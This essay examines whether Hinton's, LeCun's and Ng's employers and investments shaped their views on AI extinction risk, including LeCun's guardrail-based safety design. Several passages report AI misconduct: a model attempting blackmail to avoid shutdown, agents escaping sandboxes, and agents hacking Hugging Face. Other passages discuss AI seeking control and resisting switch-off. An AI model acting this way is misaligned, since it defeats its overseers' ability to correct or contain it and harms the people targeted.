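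He was blunter a month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said the media loved the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, and that "it's a great story and it's a myth". He said his boss had offered to let him stay, do safety research and say what he liked, but he had refused because it "just didn't feel right".

Hinton's accounts of why he left are more consistent than the word "myth" suggests. He gave his age as the first reason in all four of his longer answers, two of them from the week he resigned. He mentioned self-censorship in both years. In his short statements, including the October 2023 post aimed at Ng, he mentioned only his wish to speak. Newspapers quoted these short statements most.

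Hinton contradicted himself on whether he could have spoken freely at Google. In 2023 he said he could not while Google paid him, and in 2025 he said he could have. Both statements make sense if the obstacle was his own sense of what an employee owes his employer, which could have made him uncomfortable speaking even if Google allowed it.

The later accounts weaken the "datapoint" Hinton offered in October 2023. A 75-year-old who wants to retire gives up little by resigning, far less than Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose when he left OpenAI. Hinton's departure is therefore poor evidence of how much he would sacrifice for his view. It is better evidence that he felt constrained, since he told The Spectator so right away, while also praising Google.

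### What changed his mind

For most of his time at Google, Hinton had no fear of superhuman AI to hide. In 2015 he talked with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had made the danger of superintelligence widely known, at a Royal Society meeting in London. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports hearing him say that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070". Hinton already placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", but his worry was what political systems would do with the technology. In a 2021 speech he still called robots taking over "a very long way off", according to the Daily Times.

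Hinton has given the same two reasons for changing his mind ever since. The first was PaLM, a large language model built by Google that could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton had always treated this ability as a landmark, because he thought a system that had it must really understand the joke. He later ran a similar test on ChatGPT, using his reply to an interview request from Fox News: "Fox News is an oxy moron". According to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), ChatGPT explained that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", ChatGPT astonished him by adding that the joke compared the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug.

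The second reason came out of his own research. Near the end of his time at Google, he was studying whether language models could run on analog hardware, which would use much less energy than digital computers. This made him think about what digital computers gain from the extra energy. Their high power use and very careful manufacturing allow thousands of them to run exactly the same model. Each copy can train on different data and compute how its connections should change. All the copies then apply the average of those changes, so each benefits from what the others learned. With 10,000 copies, the model can learn from 10,000 times as much data as a single copy could see.

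People can't share knowledge this way, because no two brains have the same connections. A physicist has to teach a friend quantum mechanics slowly, in sentences. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever one of them learned, as Fortune (2023) reported.

At the MIT conference, Hinton said that the largest language models had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet he guessed that the models held a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. If so, each connection in a model stores about 100,000 times as much as a connection in the brain. He concluded that backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, might be a much better way to learn than whatever the brain does. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better.

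That belief had made the danger seem remote, because if AI was a poor imitation of the brain, researchers would have decades to think about safety. Once Hinton thought the imitation might already have the better method of learning, he expected it to overtake people soon. Neither the joke nor the copying shows that such a system would turn against us. For that he relies on a separate argument, that AI systems will form their own goals as steps toward the goals people give them, and that gaining more control helps with almost any goal.

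Google was paying Hinton while all of this happened, and his job seems to have helped change his mind. He told *The Diary of a CEO* that Google had systems much like ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT came out, and that seeing them "had a big effect on me". In this case, exposure to the company's own systems pushed an employee toward alarm.

Hinton was as relaxed about the danger of AI long before he had any connection with Google as he was while working there. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that Skynet was a neural network, because the film made his unfashionable technology look promising. A skeptic could still argue that the job delayed his change of mind, since he admits that he was slow and that other people recognized the danger 20 years earlier. But Bengio, who never took a job at a technology giant, also became more worried in early 2023, according to an Associated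 Press report in Fortune.

Hinton's history therefore contains no sign that employment distorted his beliefs. We can't rule this out either, because we don't know what he would have believed if he had stayed at the University of Toronto and never sold his company.

### What he said before he resigned

Hinton spoke publicly about the risk of human extinction during his last months at Google. On 1 March 2023 he recorded an interview with the US broadcaster CBS at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, as Lifeboat (2023) noted. CBS published it on 25 March. The interviewer asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton joked that they were between zero and 100 percent, then said it was "not inconceivable".

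In that interview, he also said things that an obedient employee might have avoided. He did not want "big for-profit companies to decide what is true". Until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but he now thought it might be 20 years or less. He said computers might soon come up with ideas for improving themselves, and people would have to think hard about how to control that. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports that he also said Google would be much more careful than Microsoft.

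By May, in his interview with Lazarus, Hinton was calling the risk "a significant chance" rather than "not inconceivable." When pressed for a figure, he said that anyone choosing between two alternatives with very little understanding of them should say 50 percent. We would expect this change in his description if he had been holding back, but some of it could reflect new evidence, and the interviews don't show how much. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, after he had recorded the CBS interview, and at the MIT conference he named its performance as one of the things that had changed his mind.

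Hinton's private thoughts and conversations offer better signs of self-censorship. He told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. The professor who urged him to speak out presumably already knew he was worried. If so, his public warnings in May matched what he had been thinking privately, as we would expect if he had been censoring himself.

Hinton can't have censored himself about extinction for more than a few months. He describes a "eureka month or two" around the arrival of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and he gave notice the following April. In between, he told a television audience that AI might wipe out humanity, so his self-censorship on the subject amounted to speaking less forcefully than he felt.

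Metz also reported that Hinton had signed neither of the two open letters about AI that circulated that spring, but he would probably have refused to sign the better-known one even if he had never worked for Google. That letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and more than 27,000 people signed it, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Two days after leaving Google, Hinton told the MIT audience that it was "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now". He thought that stopping might be rational but that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made it impossible.

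### Gebru, Mitchell and the other people at Google

The most serious objection to Hinton's conduct came from Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team. She told the Associated Press that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power, especially in 2020, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before companies turned them into popular products.

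Gebru, the technical co-lead of the ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a research paper, as Spiel Times' *Why did the ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google?* recounted. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google also forced out Mitchell, who had defended her. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for research papers on sensitive topics. In at least one case, a senior manager had told the researchers to take care to "strike a positive tone".

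This was control by management rather than self-censorship. But such control can lead to self-censorship, because researchers who have watched a company push out a colleague over a paper don't need to be told to be careful with the next one.

Hinton's late change of mind answers part of Mitchell's criticism. He could not have warned of extinction in 2020, because he did not yet believe in the danger. But his change of mind does not explain why he kept quiet about Gebru, whose research concerned existing models. He has said he dislikes saying things that would damage the company he works for, and a public defense of Gebru would have damaged Google. If Mitchell is right that he said nothing, he kept quiet about Gebru for more than two years, far longer than any silence about extinction.

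Hinton had been willing to speak about some dangers. He told One Decision that about ten years earlier he and others had written to Britain's defense ministry, asking it to regulate weapons that choose their own targets. The ministry replied first that there was nothing to worry about yet, and then that such weapons could be very useful. Criticizing weapons makers would not have embarrassed Google the way defending Gebru would have.

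Mitchell also called it "a privilege" that Hinton could jump past discrimination, hate speech and fake sexual images of women to worry about "something farther off". This part of her criticism concerns his priorities rather than his honesty. At the MIT conference, Hinton said many others had already talked about the social and economic effects and he was no expert on them. That is a fair reason for a scientist to specialize, but it would have been little comfort to the people who lost their jobs at Google for working on the nearer problems.

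### Are those who stay free to speak?

Hinton's case supports the claim that a loyal employee may hold back even when his employer doesn't ask him to. Google asked him to stay and, by his account, offered to let him say what he liked. The case therefore doesn't support the broader, popular inference that because he left to speak freely, those who stay are not free.

How far this applies to others depends on their loyalty and rank. Some employees don't share Hinton's scruples and will criticize the company that pays them. Others would never get the offer he got, because he had won the Turing Award and was about to retire, and Google had much to lose from a public quarrel with him. Gebru and Mitchell were well known in their field but had far less protection.

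The subject of a criticism may also affect how a company responds. A warning that AI might one day escape human control applies to every company in the industry, and it even implies that their products are powerful. Google would have more reason to object to a paper about the faults of a language model that Google itself is about to use. If so, working at a large company restricts what scientists say about its current products more than what they say about extinction. This would fit what happened to Hinton and Gebru, but their cases differed in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

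Hinton held back a worry, so his case also doesn't help explain people who openly argue at length that the danger is imaginary when they could have kept quiet. A critic who attributes their arguments to their jobs needs one of the other mechanisms, such as motivated reasoning or selection.

Hinton told One Decision that you can't "take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests. Taken literally, this covers beliefs as well as speech, and the experiments on role-induced bias suggest that he may be right. But the effect he went on to name was self-censorship, the only one his own career provides evidence for.

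### His financial interests

Hinton says openly that he joined Google for money. One of his sons has learning difficulties, and Hinton wanted several million dollars to make sure his son would never end up on the street. A professor's salary would not provide that much. He tried teaching an online course for Coursera, Ng's company, but "there was no money in that". So he and his two co-founders auctioned DNNresearch among several large companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million.

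By 2023 Hinton had probably achieved what he went to Google for. Such an employee has less to fear from offending his employer than a younger one with a mortgage and unvested shares. He still felt loyal to Google, much like the agents paid a flat fee in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

It is unclear whether Hinton kept a stake in Google after he left. He told *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025 that his savings were in shares, but he did not name the companies. If he does own Alphabet shares, his praise for Google's conduct is somewhat less credible, a problem he had hoped to avoid by resigning. His warnings about AI would be more credible, because they could reduce the value of his investment.

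He did keep an investment in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models. When a reporter at the MIT conference asked him why, Hinton said that the people at Cohere were friends of his and that he believed language models would be very helpful. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought warnings like Hinton's were harmful, and was complaining that same week about fearmongering that was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Hinton therefore still had a financial interest in AI after leaving Google, but it gave him a reason to play the danger down.

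### What he says about the people who stayed

In his July 2025 interview with One Decision, Hinton said that many people in big companies understood a lot about the risks, and that many were "downplaying the risks publicly". He made an exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he said "really wants to do something about it". Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, presented this as an accusation against "companies and CEOs", although Hinton had spoken only of people in big companies and had not named anyone who was downplaying the risks.

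Hinton's accusation of widespread self-censorship deserves some weight because he knows many of the people involved. Ilya Sutskever, one of the students he founded DNNresearch with, was chief scientist at OpenAI in 2023, and Hinton told Lazarus that they talked regularly and that Sutskever was "quite concerned". But Hinton did not tell One Decision who had said what to him in private, so nobody can compare their private views with their public ones. By then, he had also been away from Google for more than two years.

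Hassabis, the exception, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and kept his job. His case counts against the view that company scientists can't speak, since it shows that a chief executive can warn of the danger, but it is little evidence of how freely the people who report to him can speak. Hinton's praise is also convenient for Google, because the one executive he singled out runs its AI laboratory. Hinton may be right about Hassabis, but a listener who discounts praise from employees might reasonably discount praise from former employees too, though by less.

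In an interview with Fortune, Hinton also offered a more ordinary explanation for why researchers neglect the danger. He said they follow their curiosity and pursue "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognize things in images, and do not start by asking what will become of humanity. His own career fits this description. He told One Decision that he had always thought the future was far off and that there would be plenty of time to consider the dangers once the technology worked. He overlooked the risk for decades as a professor, which shows that a researcher can do so without a corporate salary.

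Hinton does not accuse LeCun of hiding anything. Speaking to *The Diary of a CEO*, he called LeCun a friend who believes that people will always control AI because they will build it to be obedient. He thought this view extreme, and also that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is confident that superhuman AI would wipe everyone out. Hinton's own guess was a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, which he described as "just gut".

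## LeCun and Meta: the argument from his employer

Hinton thinks LeCun is wrong about existential risk but accepts that he is sincere. Other critics have pointed to LeCun's employer. On 29 October 2023 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and safety advocate, told LeCun that the arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing the lobbying.

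Yudkowsky had already brought up Facebook that spring, when LeCun complained that talk of doom was harming teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a leading employee of Facebook, had himself contributed to a lot of teenage depression. Several people who followed the exchange applied Upton Sinclair's remark about salaries and understanding to LeCun.

The charge reached a wider public in 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun whether people should be afraid of AI. He called the idea "complete B.S." and said AI was dumber than a cat. The headline of PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* called this the attitude to expect from "any company with so much skin in the AI game". The article offers no evidence that Meta influenced LeCun's opinion, and the headline treats his opinion as the company's. Kahn (2023) was more careful in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls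 A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, describing LeCun's dislike of licensing for large models and remarking that it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta had sided with open source.

LeCun gave his critics their best quotation in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, when he said there was "no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent". He added that the job also let him see how the company worked, and that its motives were not what outsiders imagined.

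Some of LeCun's critics don't discuss his motives. Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, attacked his reasoning and mentioned his position at Meta only to explain why his views were so influential. The post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* disagreed with some of what he said in the 2024 interview but called him "articulate / thoughtful".

Spelled out, the argument from his employer has three premises and a conclusion:

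- Meta gained if people dismissed the fear of extinction.
- LeCun had a stake in Meta.
- His public view fitted Meta's interest.
- Therefore Meta's interest explains his view.

### What Meta stood to gain

In 2023 and 2024 Meta had good reason to want the public calm about AI, because it was giving its Llama models away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta earned most of its income from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, and it benefited when outside developers improved them. Rules prompted by fear of dangerous models could have stopped Meta from releasing them this way. As Kahn reported, two US senators had already asked Meta in June 2023 whether it had been irresponsible with the first LLaMA, which soon leaked although Meta had offered it only to selected researchers.

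California's Senate Bill 1047 is an example of such rules. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the models nor modified copies of them caused a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. A company with a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, but Meta can't recall a Llama model after people have downloaded it. Meta opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open releases. LeCun also opposed it publicly, while Hinton and Bengio supported it.

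Meta did stand to gain, but by less than the critics suggest. OpenAI and Google, whose best models were closed, also opposed the bill, so Meta's opposition was partly what one would expect of any large developer. And most of the catastrophes the bill described don't require an AI to escape human control, since a terrorist could cause them with a downloaded model.

Wright made a similar complaint about LeCun. LeCun had written that people worried about AI risk only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity as soon as somebody turns it on. Wright called this a misleading description of opponents of open models, many of whom were worried about bioweapons or an attack on the financial system. Even if LeCun had convinced every legislator in California that AI would never take over, Meta would still have had to answer their objections.

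LeCun has a different answer on misuse. He told TIME that open models had been available for several years without the floods of disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered germs that people had predicted, and he compared such scenarios to James Bond villains. Meta needed this claim most, so if its interest affected anything LeCun said, it probably affected his confidence that open models were safe more than his opinion of a takeover.

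Meta's interest also changed while LeCun worked there. In July 2025 Zuckerberg, who was already spending heavily to build superintelligence, wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun kept saying that nobody was close to building it.

### His stake in the company

Meta has not published what it paid LeCun during his twelve years there. It was presumably a great deal, since by 2025 the company was offering other researchers $100 million to join.

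Fear of losing his job at Meta is a poor explanation of LeCun's views, because he also had a professorship at New York University. When Zuckerberg asked him to start a laboratory in 2013, LeCun set three conditions: he would keep his university job, he would not move to California, and the laboratory would publish its results. He described these conditions to the *Financial Times* in an interview published in January 2026 (Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). His professorship is a named chair that spans computer science, data science, neural science and engineering (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). If Meta had dismissed him for something he said about extinction, he would still have had a salary, students and a Turing Award.

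Loyalty is a better explanation of LeCun's skepticism than financial gain. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee favored their client even though they had nothing to gain from it. LeCun had a much closer tie to Meta than those agents had to their clients, because he had founded its laboratory and hired many of the people in it.

The TIME interview has a good example of this loyalty on a subject unrelated to extinction. Asked whether he was satisfied with how much hate speech Facebook's AI was catching, LeCun conceded that it was far from perfect, but said that automatic detection had risen from about 25 percent to 95 percent in five years. Facebook's published figure of this kind is the share of removed posts that its software found before a user complained, so it leaves out hateful posts that nobody removed. A company spokesman would have chosen this figure, and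 LeCun may well have believed that it answered the question.

He had a stake in Meta, then, and by his own account it had some effect on him.

### Did his view suit Meta?

LeCun's view on extinction did suit Meta in 2023, but he held it before Meta had much use for it. In February 2015, fourteen months into the job, he told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he did not believe in the Singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves at an explosive rate. He argued that progress that looks exponential generally runs into a limit. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that machines have no such history. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same year, he discussed HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts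 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He accepted that a machine pursuing a goal without constraints could do damage, and proposed writing constraints into the machine, as legislators write laws to constrain people.

He has used all three arguments ever since. When he first made them, Llama did not exist and no government was proposing to license large models. A critic can reply that Facebook was already an AI company in 2015 and had reason to avoid a panic about AI. All three statements come from his time at Facebook, so they can't show what he thought before he took the job, but they do show that he did not invent his position in 2023 to protect Llama.

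LeCun's views matched his employer's least on LLMs. In June 2023, the week after Zuckerberg told employees that generative AI would go "into every single one of our products", LeCun told reporters at a Meta research event in Paris that almost everyone would have abandoned LLMs within a few years. Kahn recounts that LeCun called their intelligence brittle and agreed with people who said such systems were not safe: "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future."

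Few companies would want their chief scientist to say that about a product they had just decided to put everywhere. A determined cynic could still find a motive, since investors were complaining that Meta lagged behind in generative AI, and a company in that position may like to hear that catching up doesn't matter.

By 2025 that explanation no longer worked. Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory for advanced models. Wang became LeCun's manager. LeCun told Heikkilä that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and that staying had become politically difficult. He was sure many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have preferred that he not tell the world LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he was not going to change his mind "because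 some dude thinks I'm wrong". eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026) noted that his warning directly contradicted Meta's investment.

This is only LeCun's account, and he gave it while raising money for a company that was betting against LLMs. He also had another reason to leave, because his research was proving useful for jet engines and heavy industry, neither of which interested Meta. But it is well documented that for at least two and a half years, he publicly disagreed with Meta, saying its main AI product could not lead to what the company said it would.

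That statement went against Meta's interest, and it is closely tied to his view of extinction, because he thinks a takeover is remote partly because LLMs can't become capable enough for one. But it didn't go against his own interest, since his research group was developing the alternative and the two approaches competed for Meta's money and attention. A scientist's attachment to his own research program can bias him as much as a salary can, and LeCun would have had that attachment at any university.

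### The technical case

If LeCun has reasons that would persuade someone with no connection to Meta, there is less need to explain his skepticism by his job there. He argues that LLMs will not become intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that the systems that eventually do will be safe because of how engineers will build them.

An LLM produces text one word (or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. In March 2024 LeCun said that LLMs had at most a primitive form of four abilities he considered essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

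He blames this partly on what the systems learn from. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text used to train a leading LLM. LeCun estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes every second. By that estimate, a four-year-old who has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours has taken in more than a million gigabytes, about 50 times as much as the LLM. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still making this argument in Paris in July 2026.

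Wright objected that bytes don't measure knowledge. The same sentence takes far more data to transmit as sound than as text, but people don't learn more by hearing it. Language is useful because it compresses what people learned from enormous amounts of experience. Wright granted that the comparison was less muddled in context, since the conversation was about whether an LLM can form a detailed picture of reality, and video may well teach some things that text can't.

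LeCun's alternative is a world model. His group at Meta built one version, I-JEPA, which learns from images with large blocks hidden. It predicts an abstract description of what each block contains rather than every missing pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A later version learns from video. LeCun said in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) that once a system can predict what will happen after an action, "you can use that for planning".

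His argument for safety depends on this kind of planning. The system considers many possible plans and predicts the outcome of each. Write *s(a)* for the outcome it predicts from plan *a*, *T* for how far that outcome falls short of the task, and *G* for the number of guardrails it breaks. The system then

chooses the *a* with the smallest *T(s(a))*, among plans for which *G(s(a))* = 0.

Suppose a household robot has to bring someone a kettle of boiling water and a child is in the way. The straight route scores best on *T*, but the robot predicts a collision, so *G* is not zero and it rejects that route. An LLM has no such step. Its developers train it to avoid harmful answers, which makes such answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. LeCun told TIME that his design would be unable "by construction" to produce an output that broke the guardrails.

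That guarantee covers only what the system predicts. If the robot does not notice the child, *G* is zero and the robot walks into the child. The guarantee also depends on the list of guardrails, and somebody has to write a *G* that covers every serious harm, including harms nobody has thought of. LeCun thinks this is easier than people claim, because societies have long experience of designing laws. But legislators often write bad laws and fix them after someone finds a loophole, and the state can usually overpower whoever found it. Designers might be unable to do either with a system cleverer than they are.

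He could reply that designers will find the loopholes early, while the systems are still weak. This is why he insists that AI will improve gradually. He compares AI to the jet airliner, which engineers made safe over decades, and told TIME that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet in 1960 and hoped for the best. TIME's editors noted that the trial and error behind modern air safety had killed thousands of passengers. People who worry about extinction fear an accident that, unlike those crashes, would leave nobody to learn from it.

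His other argument is that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. Orangutans are clever but solitary, he says, and have no desire to rule over anyone. This is a good reply to people who picture a machine with a human appetite for power, but it doesn't address Hinton's argument that a machine would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. A system with no appetite for power could still resist being switched off if being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun responds to that argument with the guardrails instead.

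In July 2025, Hinton objected that current models were already behaving badly, citing one that had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In 2023, LeCun could have answered this easily, because he agreed that LLMs were unsafe but expected the industry to drop them. More than three years later, the industry has instead put hundreds of billions of dollars into them. If LLMs, or systems built around them, turn out to lead to superhuman AI, LeCun's own description of them is a reason to worry.

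By October 2026 he had changed parts of this position. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (Park). That is a large exception, since both take reasoning, and in 2024 he had said that LLMs could not really reason. He also said that developers could fine-tune an LLM not to give dangerous answers. In 2023, according to Kahn, he had stressed the growing evidence that people could easily get around any such safeguard. So he became more reassuring about the safety of LLMs after he left Meta, which is the opposite of what the argument from his employer would lead us to expect.

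Of all the parts of LeCun's case, later events have most weakened his claim that people would not build or empower unsafe AI. Taylor (2023) reported him conceding that machines would become smarter than humans, and saying that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". That June he also told the reporters in Paris that humans were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, closed environments from which a program should not be able to escape. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped from such sandboxes, and OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do. He may be right about both, but he was now saying that leading laboratories did not understand basic cybersecurity, when his case for safety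 had relied on their competence.

None of these weaknesses suggests Meta's influence in particular. LeCun makes a real argument with some bad gaps, but an engineer who is confident in engineering might leave similar gaps at any employer.

### From a match to a cause

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Meta's interest and LeCun's opinions could match because the company influenced him, because he influenced the company, or because they chose each other for what they already had in common.

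There is good evidence that LeCun influenced Meta's position on openness. He made open publication a condition of joining in 2013, ten years before anyone accused him of defending Llama. He told Heikkilä that when Meta was preparing Llama 2, he insisted that it release the model openly. He had argued for the open-weight strategy inside the company, so he naturally defended it in public once Meta adopted it. Critics tend to picture him only as a defender of the company's strategy.

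LeCun could still be biased. People become attached to policies they have fought for, and after 2023 he could not have admitted that open models were dangerous without also admitting that he had helped cause the danger. Someone who followed his exchange with Yudkowsky suggested that the job might also leave a scientist at Meta free to argue but not to concede, because he could imagine having to explain a concession to human resources. He would then defend his position honestly but sound more certain than he was.

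Meta gave LeCun a platform. Wright thought LeCun's corporate position and scientific achievements together made his views on open source more influential than almost any other advocate's in the world. But the public would have heard from a Turing Award winner who likes to argue even without Meta. He told TIME that he could stay silent about his opinions, "but it's not so much my style".

### What he has said since leaving

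LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to Fortune (2025). If he had been dismissing existential risk against his own judgment because of his job, he could have stopped at that point.

LeCun kept dismissing existential risk after he announced his exit from Meta. In May 2026 he called the fear of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said it was depressing some high school students, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He had made the same complaint about its effect on teenagers to Yudkowsky three years earlier. In October 2026, almost a year after he announced his exit, he was just as dismissive in his interview with Forlini and in Seoul, where he also argued against the slowdown in development that Altman and Amodei had by then proposed.

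New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that LeCun had been "increasingly vocal" in his criticism of LLMs since leaving Meta. He may have held back a little while he worked there. If so, he was holding back a view that Meta disliked, and his dismissal of extinction was not hiding a private worry.

LeCun's exit is therefore strong evidence that he was neither censoring himself nor saying what Meta required. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, for three reasons.

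LeCun's views may have hardened during his twelve years at Meta, so any bias he acquired there would not disappear when he left. The law students in Spamann's experiment leaned toward their assigned side after just 40 minutes of work on the case.

He also has a reputation to protect. He has called the fear of a takeover "preposterous" and "preposterously stupid", and compared the people who hold it to an apocalyptic cult. Changing his mind would embarrass him more than it would a scientist who had only called a takeover unlikely, because he would have to apologize to many people, including the two who shared the Turing Award with him. Hinton had much less to take back when he changed his mind in 2023.

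The third reason is his new company, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Fortune (2026)). LeCun probably has a larger stake in public opinion about AI now than he did as a Meta employee. He also has not broken with Meta completely, because it planned a partnership with AMI Labs, although it did not invest.

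It is less clear which opinion would suit AMI Labs. The company needs investors to believe that LLMs are a dead end. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a world model only a 15 percent chance of beating the best LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028, so the company may have to rely on that belief for some time. A general slowdown of AI development could hurt AMI Labs, but fear of LLMs in particular ought to help it, since LeCun says he knows how to build something safer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, LeCun blamed the sandboxes, when he could have told Forlini that LLMs are uncontrollable by nature and that this was why he had founded AMI Labs. His stake in the company therefore explains his confidence that LLMs are a dead end much better than it explains his calm about rogue agents.

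The partnership with Meta doesn't seem to have made him careful either. In his interview with Heikkilä, he called Wang inexperienced and said Meta's team had "fudged" the test results for its Llama 4 model "a little bit".

### How much the exit should change the estimate

An example with invented numbers can show roughly how much this evidence should move someone who suspected Meta's influence. Suppose that before LeCun left, an observer thought there was a 50 percent chance that Meta had caused his view, meaning he would not have held it without the job. Suppose also that the chance he would still hold it in October 2026 was 50 percent if Meta had caused it, because some biases last and others fade, and 95 percent if Meta had not, because people sometimes change their minds for other reasons.

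LeCun still holds the view. The chance that Meta caused the view and it persisted is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that Meta did not cause it and it persisted is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The observer's new estimate of the chance that Meta caused the view is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475), or about 34 percent.

If LeCun had changed his mind after leaving Meta, that would have been much more informative. The corresponding figures are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the estimate would have risen to 91 percent. His departure could have badly damaged his credibility, but it did not.

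The result depends mostly on how long a bias would outlast the job, and the three objections all concern that number.

| Chance the view would persist if Meta had caused it | What someone who chose this number might believe | Estimate that Meta caused it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | He was saying what the job required | 10% |
| 0.5 | Some of the bias would have faded by now | 34% |
| 0.8 | Habit, reputation or AMI Labs would keep the view in place | 46% |
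| 0.95 | The job changed his mind for good | 50% |

Someone who accepts all three objections should barely change their estimate, but they also can't cite LeCun's persistence as a sign of bias, because on their assumptions he would have persisted either way. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the same middle assumption of 0.5, an observer who began at 20 percent would end at 12 percent, and one who began at 80 percent would end at 68 percent. LeCun's early statements and his long quarrel with Meta over LLMs are reasons to begin below 50 percent, while his admission to TIME is a reason not to begin near zero.

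LeCun admitted only that Meta colored his opinion "to some extent", but the calculation can't account for partial influence because it treats Meta's effect as all or nothing. If he had stayed at New York University, he might have thought a takeover just as unlikely but been less certain that open models were safe, or spent less time arguing about it on social media. His departure tested whether he would abandon his view, but it reveals little about whether Meta had made him hold it more firmly, because given his reputation and a new company to promote, he was unlikely to become noticeably milder within a year.

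## Ng and his companies: the argument from his investments

In 2023 Andrew Ng was running companies he had founded, and nobody could have dismissed him for warning of extinction. Self-censorship out of loyalty to an employer, which Hinton described, is therefore an unlikely explanation of Ng's views. The argument for a financial motive has to rest on what he owns. Ng has not left his businesses the way LeCun left Meta, so we can't check what he would say without them. But he has been answering questions about AI and extinction since 2015, first as an employee of Baidu and then as an owner, so we can compare what he said in each role.

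### What he owns

In the months after he left Baidu, Ng launched DeepLearning.AI, AI Fund and Landing AI, which develops AI for manufacturers (Vara, 2018, *Q&A*). He already had a stake in Coursera, which went public in 2021. In April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which pays its outside directors in shares.

| Interest | Since | What strict rules on AI models could cost it | What public fear of AI could cost it |
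|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera | 2012 | Little directly | Students for its AI courses |
| DeepLearning.AI | 2017 | Free models for students to practice on | Students, who are most of its business |
| Landing AI | 2017 | Cheap models to build on | Probably little, since its customers are manufacturers |
| AI Fund | 2018 | Cheap models for its startups, and so part of their value | Customers and recruits for its startups |
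| Amazon board seat | 2024 | Unclear, since Amazon sells access to many models and has invested in Anthropic | Demand for its cloud services, and support for new data centers |

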